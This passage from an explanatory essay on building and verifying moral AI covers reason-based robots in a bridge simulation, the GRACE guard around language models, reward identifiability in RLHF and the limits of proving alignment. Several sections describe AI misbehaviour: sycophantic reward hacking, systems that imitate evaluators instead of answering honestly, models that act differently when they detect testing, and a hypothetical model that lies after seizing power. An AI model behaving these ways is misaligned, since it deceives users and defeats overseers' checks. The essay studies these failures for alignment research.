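Both problems have fairly simple remedies. The robot could check each correction for cycles and ask the judge to resolve them. It could also rank a new rule above only those followed rules that conflict with it in the situation at hand, since it can already detect such conflicts. The second change would bring the robot closer to the paper that inspired its update rule, *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* by Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty (2022). They model moral learning on the way common-law courts follow precedent. A decision ranks the winning reason above the reasons for deciding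 the other way, and later decisions must be consistent with the priorities already set. Someone being on the bridge is not a reason against closing a gate within the robot's reach, so in their model the judge's correction would not have created a priority.

### What the design guarantees

Baum and colleagues guarantee that the robot will restrict itself to morally justified actions if it learns valid reasons from the feedback. This condition has at least five parts.

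1. The labels are correct. The robot reads the facts from labels that the simulation attaches to each state, such as "someone is drowning". A real robot would have to recognise these facts by itself.
2. The map from obligations to movements is correct. Baum and colleagues take it as given for every state and describe learning it as a challenge for later work.
3. The corrections are consistent and produce no cycles, which requires a consistent judge and an update rule without the flaw in the gate example.
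4. The robot has met every conflict that matters and received a correction for it. A robot that picks the right rule by luck gets no correction, so the next time it picks at random again.
5. The judge's reasons are good ones.

If the judge's reasons are bad but everything else holds, the robot still conforms to what its teacher meant, and only soundness fails.

Part of the guarantee does not depend on the judge. The robot chooses between obligations using only the labels, the rules and their order, so, as in ETHAN, no reward can override its choice. Once the robot has ranked the rules that conflict, the same facts always lead to the same obligation. This makes it more stable than the points robot, but only in the step from facts to obligations, and it also has to carry those obligations out.

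### Tests in the bridge world

Lisa Dargasz built the robot for her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (April 2025). The explicit rules determine the robot's obligation, and three neural networks handle its movements. One network delivers packages, one performs rescues, and one predicts which moves would push someone off the bridge. If the obligation is a rescue, the rescue network takes full control. If it is only to avoid pushing anyone, the delivery network keeps control, and a shield blocks the moves that the third network predicts would push someone off.

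The main test used a seven-by-seven grid. One person crosses the bridge while another walks along the southern shore and eventually falls into the water. After training the networks, Dargasz gave the robot 100 episodes of feedback from an automated judge programmed to put rescues first. The robot learned both rules and the intended order. In 1,000 test episodes, it delivered every package. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot made 631 rescues. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, and it had detected a conflict between its duties in 44 episodes.

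The matching totals alone do not prove that the pushes happened in those episodes, but Dargasz also examined the network that predicts pushes and found that it flagged exactly the moves that led onto an occupied bridge field. The shield therefore seems to have worked whenever it was active, and the robot pushed people only when the rescue rule had overridden it.

For comparison, she trained a rival robot on rewards alone, with the ethical weight that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method prescribes. On this map the rival did better. It made every delivery, carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes in which someone was in the water, and never pushed anyone. It had learned to let the other person clear the bridge first, since the drowning person could survive a short delay. It had also learned to wait where people fall in. The reason-based robot turned round only after someone had fallen, and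 by then it had often delivered its package.

Dargasz argues that the rival had overfitted to the timing of one simulation and that nobody would want a real robot to rely on such details. Her judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat, and putting the rescue first is defensible without that knowledge. This is a fair point about deployment, but the 44 pushes were still unnecessary, because waiting briefly would have saved everyone. A human rescuer would also check whether the man in the water was struggling or floating calmly. The robot's rules cannot make this distinction, since they include only whether someone is drowning.

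A further test shows a drawback of this. Dargasz started every episode in the hard case, gave each collision a 50% chance of pushing the person in, and varied the chance that a drowning person would die at each step. When that chance was 10%, the robot made 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes and pushed people in 456 times. When it was 30%, the robot made only 413 rescues and pushed people in 450 times. The robot applied the same priority in both settings, as its design guarantees, but a judge who saw the second set of results might well want a different one.

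Dargasz also trained both robots on two other maps, then changed each map slightly and tested the robots again without retraining them. On one map, people fell into the water from the shore during training and from a bridge after the change. The other map had two bridges, and a person permanently blocked the left one during training and the right one after the change. The table gives the results before and after each change. A robot loses one point for each push. When the left bridge was blocked, the reason-based robot started every episode from the same corner.

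| Test (1,000 episodes) | Robot | Deliveries | Rescues / episodes with someone in the water | Push score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls on the shore (training map) | reason-based | 1,000 | 536 / 537 | −17 |
| Falls on the shore (training map) | reward-trained | 1,000 | 877 / 877 | 0 |
| Falls on a bridge (changed map) | reason-based | 1,000 | 99 / 396 | 0 |
| Falls on a bridge (changed map) | reward-trained | 1,000 | 61 / 791 | −7 |
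| Left bridge blocked (training map) | reason-based | 1,000 | not tested | 0 |
| Left bridge blocked (training map) | reward-trained | 1,000 | not tested | 0 |
| Right bridge blocked (changed map) | reason-based | 1,000 | not tested | −438 |
| Right bridge blocked (changed map) | reward-trained | 477 | not tested | −195 |

When the blocked bridge changed, the rival reached its goal in fewer than half the episodes. But the reason-based robot pushed people more than twice as often on the same map, so the results do not show that explicit reasons work better. The reason-based robot still had its rule against pushing and had detected no conflict that could have justified breaking it. However, its network for predicting pushes had only been exposed to a person blocking the left bridge, and it failed to detect the danger on the right one.

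The explicit design was easier to repair. When people fell into the water in a new place, Dargasz only had to train a new rescue network and could leave the rules unchanged. For the blocked bridge, retraining the network that predicts pushes stopped the pushing but cut deliveries to 586 out of 1,000. After she also retrained the delivery network, the robot made all 1,000 deliveries without pushing anyone. The rival did equally well on that map, but only after she calculated a new ethical weight and trained the rival from scratch. On a larger map with three bridges, calculating the weight exceeded the two-hour limit, while the reason-based robot made 568 rescues in the 577 episodes in which someone was in the water.

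### The same rules, but different movements

Dargasz also found that the robot behaved differently from the judge even though their reasoning matched. Both had the same two rules in the same order, but they differed on which movements count as following them.

The judge took not pushing anyone to mean that the robot should stay off the bridge while another person was on it, and stop if it was already on the bridge. The robot's network had learned only to avoid collisions, so the robot walked onto an occupied bridge and up to the person. For rescues, the judge expected the robot to take the shortest path to whoever had fallen in first. Dargasz had rewarded the rescue network only once nobody was left in the water, and it learned to start with the nearest person. In one case, the robot pushed someone in on its way to a rescue and then pulled that person out first.

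The judge kept sending corrections, but they had no effect because the robot's rules already contained everything in them. A correction can add a rule or change a priority, but it cannot change what a network does once a rule has activated it, because the networks learn from rewards that Dargasz wrote separately. A teacher therefore cannot use corrections to change how the robot carries out a rescue.

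This also limits how faithful the robot's explanations are. In the test where falls happened in a new place, the robot kept heading for the old one. It would correctly record that it had set out on a rescue because someone was drowning. That explains why the rescue network took over, but not why the robot went to a place where nobody was drowning. Most likely, the network had learned the route to the old spot as part of its rescue strategy. The stated reason faithfully explains the choice of obligation, but the robot's movements come from a network with no stated reasons.

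Her tests could not reveal problems with the other assumptions, because the simulation supplied perfect labels and the automated judge was consistent and used the same two rules that the robot was supposed to learn. Of the assumptions that she could test, only the map from obligations to movements failed.

### A moral module around a language model

In January 2026, Jahn and colleagues presented GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt), which extends the design to almost any kind of agent. The agent inside can be a language model, and it needs no modification. GRACE divides each decision into three steps.

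1. A moral module applies explicit default rules to the situation and lists the permitted types of action, such as "report the risk of harm".
2. The agent proposes a concrete action, such as calling a certain number.
3. A guard checks whether the action belongs to a permitted type, and blocks it if it does not.

Their example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It must protect sensitive data, and it must follow the patient's explicit wishes, which take priority. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so the assistant may not disclose it, and it does nothing. The judge, whom GRACE calls the moral advisor, objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The assistant adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the rule on data. In the worked example, Jahn and colleagues rank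 a new rule above every rule that was triggered, including any the agent was not following, so GRACE can also learn priorities that nobody taught.

Next, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The duty to report now conflicts with the duty to follow his wishes, and the assistant has not learned which takes priority. The robot at the bridge would pick one at random. GRACE permits both and lets the language model choose. Jahn and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the model can estimate how serious the danger is. But the patient's life may then depend on a decision by the part of the system whose reasons nobody can read. The moral module can show that reporting was permitted, but not why the model did or didn't report.

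The guard is best at checks with a clear answer. In the example, it rejects the call if the number does not belong to an emergency service. It could also block a message that contains the patient's address. Duties to act are harder to enforce, since blocking a bad action does not produce a good one. They also need a deadline. Dargasz explains this with a person who is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. If the rule says only that the robot must help eventually, no finite delay breaks it, because the robot could still help later.

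The check can also pass an action that violates a duty, because Jahn and colleagues require the action to belong to only one permitted type. Suppose the assistant has to protect the patient's data and follow his wish to talk about his job, and can easily do both. A reply about his job that reveals his address to a third party would pass because it fits one of the two types. The bridge robot avoids this problem because its shield allows only moves that conform to every rule the robot is following. GRACE could avoid it by combining compatible duties into a single type.

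GRACE depends on getting the facts right, which is much harder in a conversation than on a grid. "I will hurt myself" clearly triggers the rule on foreseeable harm, but a patient who writes that he has found a new home for his dog may mean the same thing, or he may be moving house. If the moral module misses the danger, the guard will enforce the wrong list of permitted actions.

Jahn and colleagues write in their abstract that the symbolic rules support formal verification and "statistical guarantees of alignment", and they repeat this in the version published in July 2026. They demonstrate neither, since the paper contains no proof about a particular guard, no measured error rate and no bound on failures. A statistical guarantee would require at least an error rate for the guard, measured on conversations like those the assistant will have. It would also require a separate error rate for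 the labels, because even a perfect guard cannot correct for a danger that the labels miss.

Jahn and colleagues also mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible. Dargasz released both as software in January 2026, but the paper reports no results from either. The reinforcement learning implementation has the same name, RBAMA, as the robot in her thesis, so the thesis gives some idea of how such an agent performs. For language models, the therapy assistant is still only a worked example of how the design is supposed to work. They plan to measure how much the moral module reduces performance, how reliably agents comply, and whether real people can give useful corrections.

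### Who may be the moral judge

Since the robot adopts whatever reasons its judge gives, choosing the judge is an ethical decision. Jahn and colleagues allow the judge to be a user, an overseer, a committee of experts, a set of norms agreed through public reasoning, or a mixture of these, and they give the judge the final say. Letting the user be the judge seems risky in their example, because the patient who plans to hurt himself could teach the assistant that his wishes always come first.

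Dargasz thinks that not just anyone should have this authority, because they would impose their moral views on everyone else. She is also wary of simply following public opinion, which can rest on vague intuitions and would make popularity the test of what is right. She suggests involving ethicists and giving the robot an initial set of rules that many ethical theories support. This should work well for the easy lessons, since under almost any theory, the fact that someone is drowning is a reason to rescue them. It helps less with the priorities among rules, which matter only when duties conflict, because ethicists disagree about them.

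She also points to research on voting and public deliberation as a way of choosing judges. If a group then votes on each correction, its decisions can be inconsistent even when every judge is consistent, which is an old problem in voting theory. Suppose three judges rank the duties of rescuing (R), waiting (W) and delivering urgent medicine (M). The first judge ranks them R, W, M, the second W, M, R, and the third M, R, W. Different majorities then put rescuing above waiting, waiting above medicine, and medicine above rescuing.

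A robot that learns from these votes ends up with a cycle of priorities. Dargasz's version of the update makes this worse by also adding every priority that follows from the others. Because waiting ranks above medicine and medicine above rescuing, the update ranks waiting above rescuing, although the majority voted for the opposite. Each of the three duties now ranks above both of the others. When any two of them conflict, they defeat each other, and the robot has no obligation to do either. A committee can avoid this by agreeing on a complete order before correcting the robot, but then it has to settle the hard cases in advance, which learning from corrections was meant to make unnecessary.

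## What human feedback can and cannot settle

The moral judge at the bridge gives a reason with every correction, but people who compare a language model's answers usually just pick the better one. The reward model must infer what they value from these choices. This is possible only if the reward is identifiable, meaning that the data determine it uniquely, at least in the respects that matter. Several theorems establish when human feedback determines the reward and when it leaves the reason behind the choices undetermined.

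### Honest answers in a pleasing tone

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer a reward *r* and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The probability that people choose answer A over answer B is the logistic function of *r*(A) − *r*(B). If the rewards are equal, people choose each answer half the time. If the rewards differ by 2, people choose the answer with the higher reward 88% of the time, and if they differ by 4, 98% of the time.

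Suppose that *h* is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one, and that *p* is 1 for a pleasing tone and 0 for a blunt one. In every training pair, one answer is honest and pleasing and the other is neither. People pick the better answer 88% of the time. Later, a user asks about a hopeless business plan, and the model can either tell him bluntly that it will fail or praise it warmly. Three possible rewards make these predictions:

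| Reward | Better answer wins in training | Honest, blunt answer beats dishonest, pleasing one |
|---|---|---|
| 2*h* | 88% | 88% |
| 2*p* | 88% | 12% |
| *h* + *p* | 88% | 50% |

More pairs of the same kind would not help, because every reward *ah* + *bp* with *a* + *b* = 2 fits them equally well. That includes 5*h* − 3*p*, which penalizes a pleasing tone. Real data are rarely so uniform, but they can still contain very little information about how to weigh honesty against tone. If 10 pairs out of 10,000 set the two against each other and the rest are like those above, all of that information comes from those 10 choices. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists the length of an answer and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, among the features that reward models often exploit in practice.

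Some ambiguity in learned rewards is harmless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that pairwise data identify only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. Nor does it change which answer is best. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that gives each answer a spread as well as an average reward. In that model, multiplying all averages and spreads by the same number doesn't change the predictions either. Labels that compare single answers with two fixed thresholds remove this ambiguity, but they could not separate honesty from tone if honesty and the preferred tone always appeared together in the labelled answers.

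The harmful kind also occurs in language models. *Learning from Failures* (2025) considers rewards that are weighted sums of the numbers a language model uses to represent an answer, and notes that many different weightings explain the same preferences. In the example above, every training pair differs by (1, 1) in honesty and tone, so adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the weights changes no predictions for those pairs. A language model uses far more than two numbers to represent an answer, which leaves room for many such changes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies, but that comparisons identify the reward only partially, and only within the range of cases they cover.

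### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of this ambiguity would remain with infinite data. The analysis assumes finitely many states and actions and a judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If the judge compares all possible stretches of behaviour with one another, the comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen in that world, leaving open only the rewards for impossible events. Such a judge would have to compare the honest, blunt answer with the dishonest, pleasing one, which would distinguish 2*h* from 2*p*. The ambiguity in the example therefore comes from the choice of pairs, not from the use of comparisons as such.

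The theorem needs a judge who makes mistakes, because the robot infers how much better one option is from how often the judge picks the worse one. If the judge prefers an option 88% of the time, the difference in reward is smaller than if they prefer it 98% of the time. From a judge who never makes mistakes, the robot could learn only the order of the options. At the bridge, this judge might prefer a quick delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to a delivery in which the robot pushes someone into the water. The robot still could not work out whether saving a minute is worth a 1% risk of a push. But human errors are unlikely to follow the formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that learning algorithms usually rest on a false model of the people who supply the data.

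More ambiguity remains if the judge compares only whole episodes from the start. The data then allow any reward that adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the original for moving from state *s* to state *s*′, where Φ is a score for states that has the same value at every starting point, and γ is the factor by which the robot discounts later rewards. For example, one reward could give the robot points only for pulling a drowning man out, while another also added points for every step towards him and subtracted points for every step away. Both have the same optimal policies, so the difference is harmless to someone who cares only about conduct. But it leaves open whether being near the man counts for anything in itself, which matters to someone who wants to know the robot's reason.

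A reward learned from demonstrations can become much less reliable when a machine is deployed in a world that differs from the one it was trained in. Suppose a robot slips on half of its steps onto a wet plank. A reward of 10 for a safe step and −10 for a slip averages 0, as does a reward of 0 for both, so both fit the same demonstrations. If the plank becomes more slippery and the robot slips 90% of the time, the averages are −8 and 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new world, a reward that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can give that action any average value. Complete comparisons avoid this problem because the judge compares the slip with the safe step directly. They still do not determine the reward for steps that were impossible in training, such as walking through a gate that was always locked.

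### A judge of unknown rationality

A rater who keeps choosing the pleasing answer might value flattery, or she might value honesty but be bad at resisting flattery. The Bradley–Terry model rules out the second explanation because it assumes that people's errors are random and that they choose the better option more often than not.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could infer without such an assumption. It describes a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. Even an observer who knows the whole policy cannot recover the reward, because every reward is compatible with that policy under some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π. Whatever an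 assistant with no other information does, the person might have a reward under which the assistant's loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations then do very well:

- The person values nothing and acts from fixed habit.
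- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always does it.
- The person values the opposite of what they do, and always makes the worst choice by their own standards.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and these three explanations contain hardly anything more. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost no complexity. The explanation that a lifeguard wants to save swimmers and is good at it is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the lifeguard wants them to drown and is very bad at letting them drown.

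The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and the mistakes they tend to make. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives.

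The proof does not depend on the agent being human. Even if we knew what a robot would do in every possible state, we could not deduce its operative reason from that alone. We would have to look inside the robot or assume something about how it makes decisions.

### Accurate rewards and correct feedback

Developers can test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. A low error on these does not ensure that the language model will behave well, because reinforcement learning changes which answers it writes.

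Suppose that ordinary answers deserve a reward of 0 and the reward model gives them 0. One answer in 10,000 is harmful and deserves −10, but the reward model gives it +10. The average error is only 20/10,000, or 0.002. However, the language model is then trained to write answers that score highly, with a standard penalty for drifting from the original model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 2, harmful answers rise from 0.01% to about 1.5% of all answers. With β = 1, they make up 69%, and with β = 0.5, nearly all.

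A low enough average error would still give a guarantee. The error on any kind of answer is at most the average error divided by that kind's share of the data. To guarantee an error of at most 1 point on a kind that makes up one in 10,000 answers, developers need an average error of 0.0001 or less, a twentieth of the error in the example. This becomes less practical as the dangerous answers get rarer.

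Correct feedback does not settle which reasons a system has learned either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study systems that answer questions about things their trainers cannot observe. They call an answer honest if it reports what the system considers most probable. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. One system learns to report whether the code is correct, and another learns to predict what the engineer will say. The two systems have identical training records but differ later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

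The theorem covers any training method that does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training. Such a method may produce a system that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system becomes an imitator, because honest answers lose reward.

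The theorem concerns training that is "indifferent" between solutions. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and one of these methods might favour honesty. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this. It does rule out certainty based on behaviour alone, even though Friedl and colleagues make the rather generous assumption that the system and its trainers describe the world with the same variables.

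### A driving test for values

Checking a finished machine can be easier than working out everything it values. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design a short test, like a driving test, that any robot can take. They count a robot as aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward.

One test world is a small island surrounded by water. The human assigns 50 points to the goal, −1 to each ordinary field and −50 to water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot in this world: whether it would rather go to the goal or cross more ordinary fields, and whether it would rather cross ordinary fields or enter the water. The method starts from all the choices that are better or worse under the human's reward. Each gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. Most of these inequalities follow from others, so the test needs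 only the rest.

The proof assumes that the robot chooses rationally according to a fixed reward, that this reward is a weighted sum of features the robot shares with the human, and that the robot's answers reflect the reward. Under these conditions, a tester could also expose the reward 2*p* by asking the model to choose between the honest, blunt answer and the dishonest, pleasing one. But she would first have to think of tone as a possible feature.

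Testers who can only watch what a robot does cannot verify its alignment exactly, because a robot that chooses at random might act correctly today and differently in the same state tomorrow. Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and the same human reward. The tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it. Much of the stability that this result appears to guarantee comes from the assumption that the robot pursues one reward everywhere.

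They also tried approximate tests in a driving simulator. With simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of these needed only six questions. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%.

A language model could also detect that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot single out one hypothesis about a model's values if some possible models detect signs of testing and behave differently when they find them. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as proof that verification is always impossible. The tests would provide more evidence if we could assume limits on how a model behaves outside them.

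### Feedback that names its reason

The simplest remedy for the ambiguity between honesty and tone is for raters to say which one they had in mind. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this on simulated robot arms. Each scene contained a large cube and a small one, and the robot had to handle the large one. In training, the large cube was always red when the task was to pick it up or pull it, and always blue when the task was to push or place it. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked whether the learned reward still preferred the right behaviour.

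The method represents a clip of the robot's behaviour and the sentence "the cube is larger" as lists of numbers. It splits the clip's representation into a part that points in the same direction as the sentence's and a part unrelated to it. Training makes the first part account for the preference between two clips and keeps the second part's contribution equal for both. The table gives the share of comparisons each reward model got right from camera images in the task of picking up a cube.

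| Training | Original colours | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task, comparisons only | 83% | 17% |
| Four tasks, comparisons only | 87% | 53% |
| Four tasks, with the reason as an extra prediction task | 87% | 81% |
| Four tasks, with the preference tied to the reason | 98% | 96% |

On the pulling task, the reward model trained on that task alone fell from 100% to 5%. A developer who tested it only on the original colours would have found no errors.

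Part of the improvement came from the extra tasks, in which the large cube was sometimes red and sometimes blue. The stated reason probably depends on this variety too, because the same sentence accompanied both red and blue cubes, which had their size in common. If every large cube had been red, the network could have learned to associate "larger" with red. Likewise, a rater who writes "because it is honest" on every pleasing, honest answer helps only if the reward model has learned elsewhere what honesty is.

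The reasons in this experiment came from a program and were always correct, but people will sometimes leave their reasons out or get them wrong. Missing reasons did surprisingly little damage. In a version without camera images, Hwang and colleagues gave reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, and accuracy after the colour swap was still 78%, compared with 54% for a model trained on one task without reasons.

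Irrelevant reasons are more of a problem. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) shows theoretically that reasons can reduce the number of comparisons needed when they contain little beyond what predicts the preference. In its experiments, irrelevant reasons hampered learning, and general reasons helped more than detailed ones. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) also asked for preferences about single features, which sped up learning most when few of the six features in its setting mattered.

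Other researchers try to find the intended features without asking for reasons. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that this is possible under certain conditions. One condition is that the data come from several environments that differ only in irrelevant features. The training pairs with honest, pleasing answers don't meet it, because tone never varies independently of honesty. Somebody also has to decide which features are irrelevant. A pleasing tone should not influence a verdict on a business plan, but it might reasonably count when the user is grieving.

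Naming a reason does not bind a neural network to follow it as a rule would, and the results with the cubes show that the reason's effect depends heavily on how it is used in training.

### How many cases are enough

One can calculate how many cases an agent with explicit rules needs to learn from. Suppose a robot already has ten moral rules and must learn their order of priority. No two rules rank equally, so there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. A teacher gives the correct verdict on a series of random cases, and the robot adopts any order that agrees with all the verdicts. A bound on the number of cases follows in three steps.

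1. Call an order bad if its verdicts are wrong in more than 1% of cases. The chance that a particular bad order agrees with the teacher on *m* random cases is less than 0.99^*m*, which is less than e^(−0.01*m*).
2. There are at most 10! bad orders, so the chance that any of them survives all *m* cases is less than 10! × e^(−0.01*m*).
3. This is at most 1% if *m* is at least 100 × (ln 10! + ln 100) = 100 × (15.10 + 4.61), or about 1,971.

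After 1,971 cases, we can be 99% confident that the robot's verdicts will be wrong in at most 1% of future cases. The number of cases needed grows slowly as rules are added, and 20 rules need about 4,695. This holds only if future cases come from the same source as the training cases, the teacher makes no mistakes, and the correct order of the rules is among those the robot considers.

The same calculation is useless for a neural network. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so the formula requires about a trillion cases. A guarantee for such a network would need a different argument.

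Even for the ten rules, the bound applies only to verdicts, not to the reasons for them. If everyone drowning in the training cases was an employee, the rules "rescue employees who are drowning" and "rescue anyone who is drowning" would give the same verdicts and take the same number of cases to learn. The robot also did not learn what its rules refer to, because its designers specified that in advance.

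The remaining 1% can also contain the cases that matter most. Suppose the duty to rescue conflicts with the duty to wait in one case out of 5,000. There is a 67% chance that this conflict never appears in 1,971 cases. If it does not appear, and other cases do not indirectly settle which duty takes priority, the robot may get every such conflict wrong and still stay within the bound. If the source never produces the conflict, collecting more cases from it will not show which duty should take priority. The robot may still meet the conflict after deployment, when its cases come from somewhere else.

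### Whether simplicity or wider data selects the intended reason

An optimist could accept all these theorems and still expect training to find the right reason in practice, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns and "be honest" may be simpler than the alternatives. Developers can also collect more varied data.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the classic experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to avoid enemies and obstacles and reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. "Go right" was a simpler goal than "find the coin", so a preference for simplicity favoured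 the wrong goal.

In another experiment, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither colour nor shape is obviously the simpler goal, and the training reward favoured neither, so the preference must have come from the network and the training method. A tendency towards simplicity therefore helps only if the intended reason is simple for that particular network.

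The agent missed the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. But the researchers knew that they had to vary the coin's position. The levels already varied in many other ways, but this had not helped. In a further maze experiment, they placed the goal at random within a region in one corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

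*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to make better use of rare informative cases. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 1,000 and is worth 10 points. An agent that always goes right loses only 0.01 points on average, which ordinary training may never correct. But on the unusual level, its regret, the shortfall from the best possible score, is 10 points. Training that minimises the largest expected regret therefore concentrates on such levels. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average score, but not under this objective. In its experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that the theory requires. The method also needs levels that separate the two goals and a correct reward on those levels, but in RLHF the reward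 on unusual cases may not be correct.

Language models can also learn the wrong goal from correctly labelled data. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the training questions were multiple-choice, and the correct answer was always option A. The models learned to favour that position, and their behaviour also shifted on data outside the training set. Further training with the correct answers in varied positions reversed the change, though unevenly. Developers can easily test for this shortcut by reordering the options. To test for honesty in the same way, they need cases where the honest answer displeases people, and raters who still prefer it.

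## What can be proved about a trained network

Researchers found the shortcuts in those experiments by changing the relevant feature, such as the colour of a cube or the position of a coin. A verifier with full access to a finished network can also read every weight, run the network on any input, and overwrite any number inside it while it runs. Even with this access, which nobody has to a human colleague, it is not obvious that she could prove which reason the network acts on, and several theorems appear to imply that she couldn't.

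### No checker for every agent

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) considers an agent that alternates between acting and receiving an observation from its environment. The record of these actions and observations is called a history, and a set of rules classifies each history as good or bad. Jilk assumes that some histories are bad, but that an agent with a good history can always find an action that keeps it good. He then proves that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it always acts well.

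The proof relies on Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what a program computes. For example, a version of the bridge robot could stand still while running any chosen program, one step per turn, and push the nearest person into the water if the program finishes. This robot behaves well for ever only if the program never finishes. An algorithm that could check all such robots could therefore tell whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

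The theorem is about a single checker that works for every agent, but a verifier usually needs to check only one. Jilk accepts that somebody may still prove that a particular agent behaves well. This is easy for an agent that never does anything. He expects such proofs to be very laborious for capable agents, because each change to the code requires a new proof, and a proof about an agent that learns must cover everything it might learn from. If a network's weights no longer change, a proof about it doesn't have to cover future learning.

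The theorem does not apply to most networks. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that an ordinary network performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops. A verifier could in principle run it on all 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits and check each output. This is feasible for a small grid. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are about 10^4,699 prompts of 1,000 tokens, so no computer will ever finish the check. The problem can also become undecidable again if the model runs in a loop as an agent and nothing ensures that the loop ends. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building in a limit on the number of steps. They also recommend assembling systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe, so that nobody has to judge an arbitrary finished system.

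Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, call a related theorem about censoring language models "difficult to apply to real-world models". They instead study a problem of computing time. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can even approximate a certain bound on how many mistakes a model will make when it answers forbidden requests. This is a worst-case result about a simplified model of how language models produce text, but computing time seems to be the more serious obstacle in practice.

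Jilk also warns against proving the wrong thing. Developers could give an agent a small component that can only output "I will choose a good action" or "I will choose a bad action", and easily prove that it always outputs the first. The agent would then have provably good intentions, but the proof wouldn't cover what the rest of the agent does. Jilk makes a milder version of this criticism of earlier proofs by Dennis and Fisher's group, which left out perception and movement. A proof about an operative reason isn't worth much unless it connects something inside the network both to the facts outside and to the action.

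### Rival functions without end

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that nobody can reliably establish what a language model has learned. He made this argument in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). He compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All evidence from before that date fits both functions. That date has passed, but the evidence still can't rule out a function with a later date, such as one in 2027.

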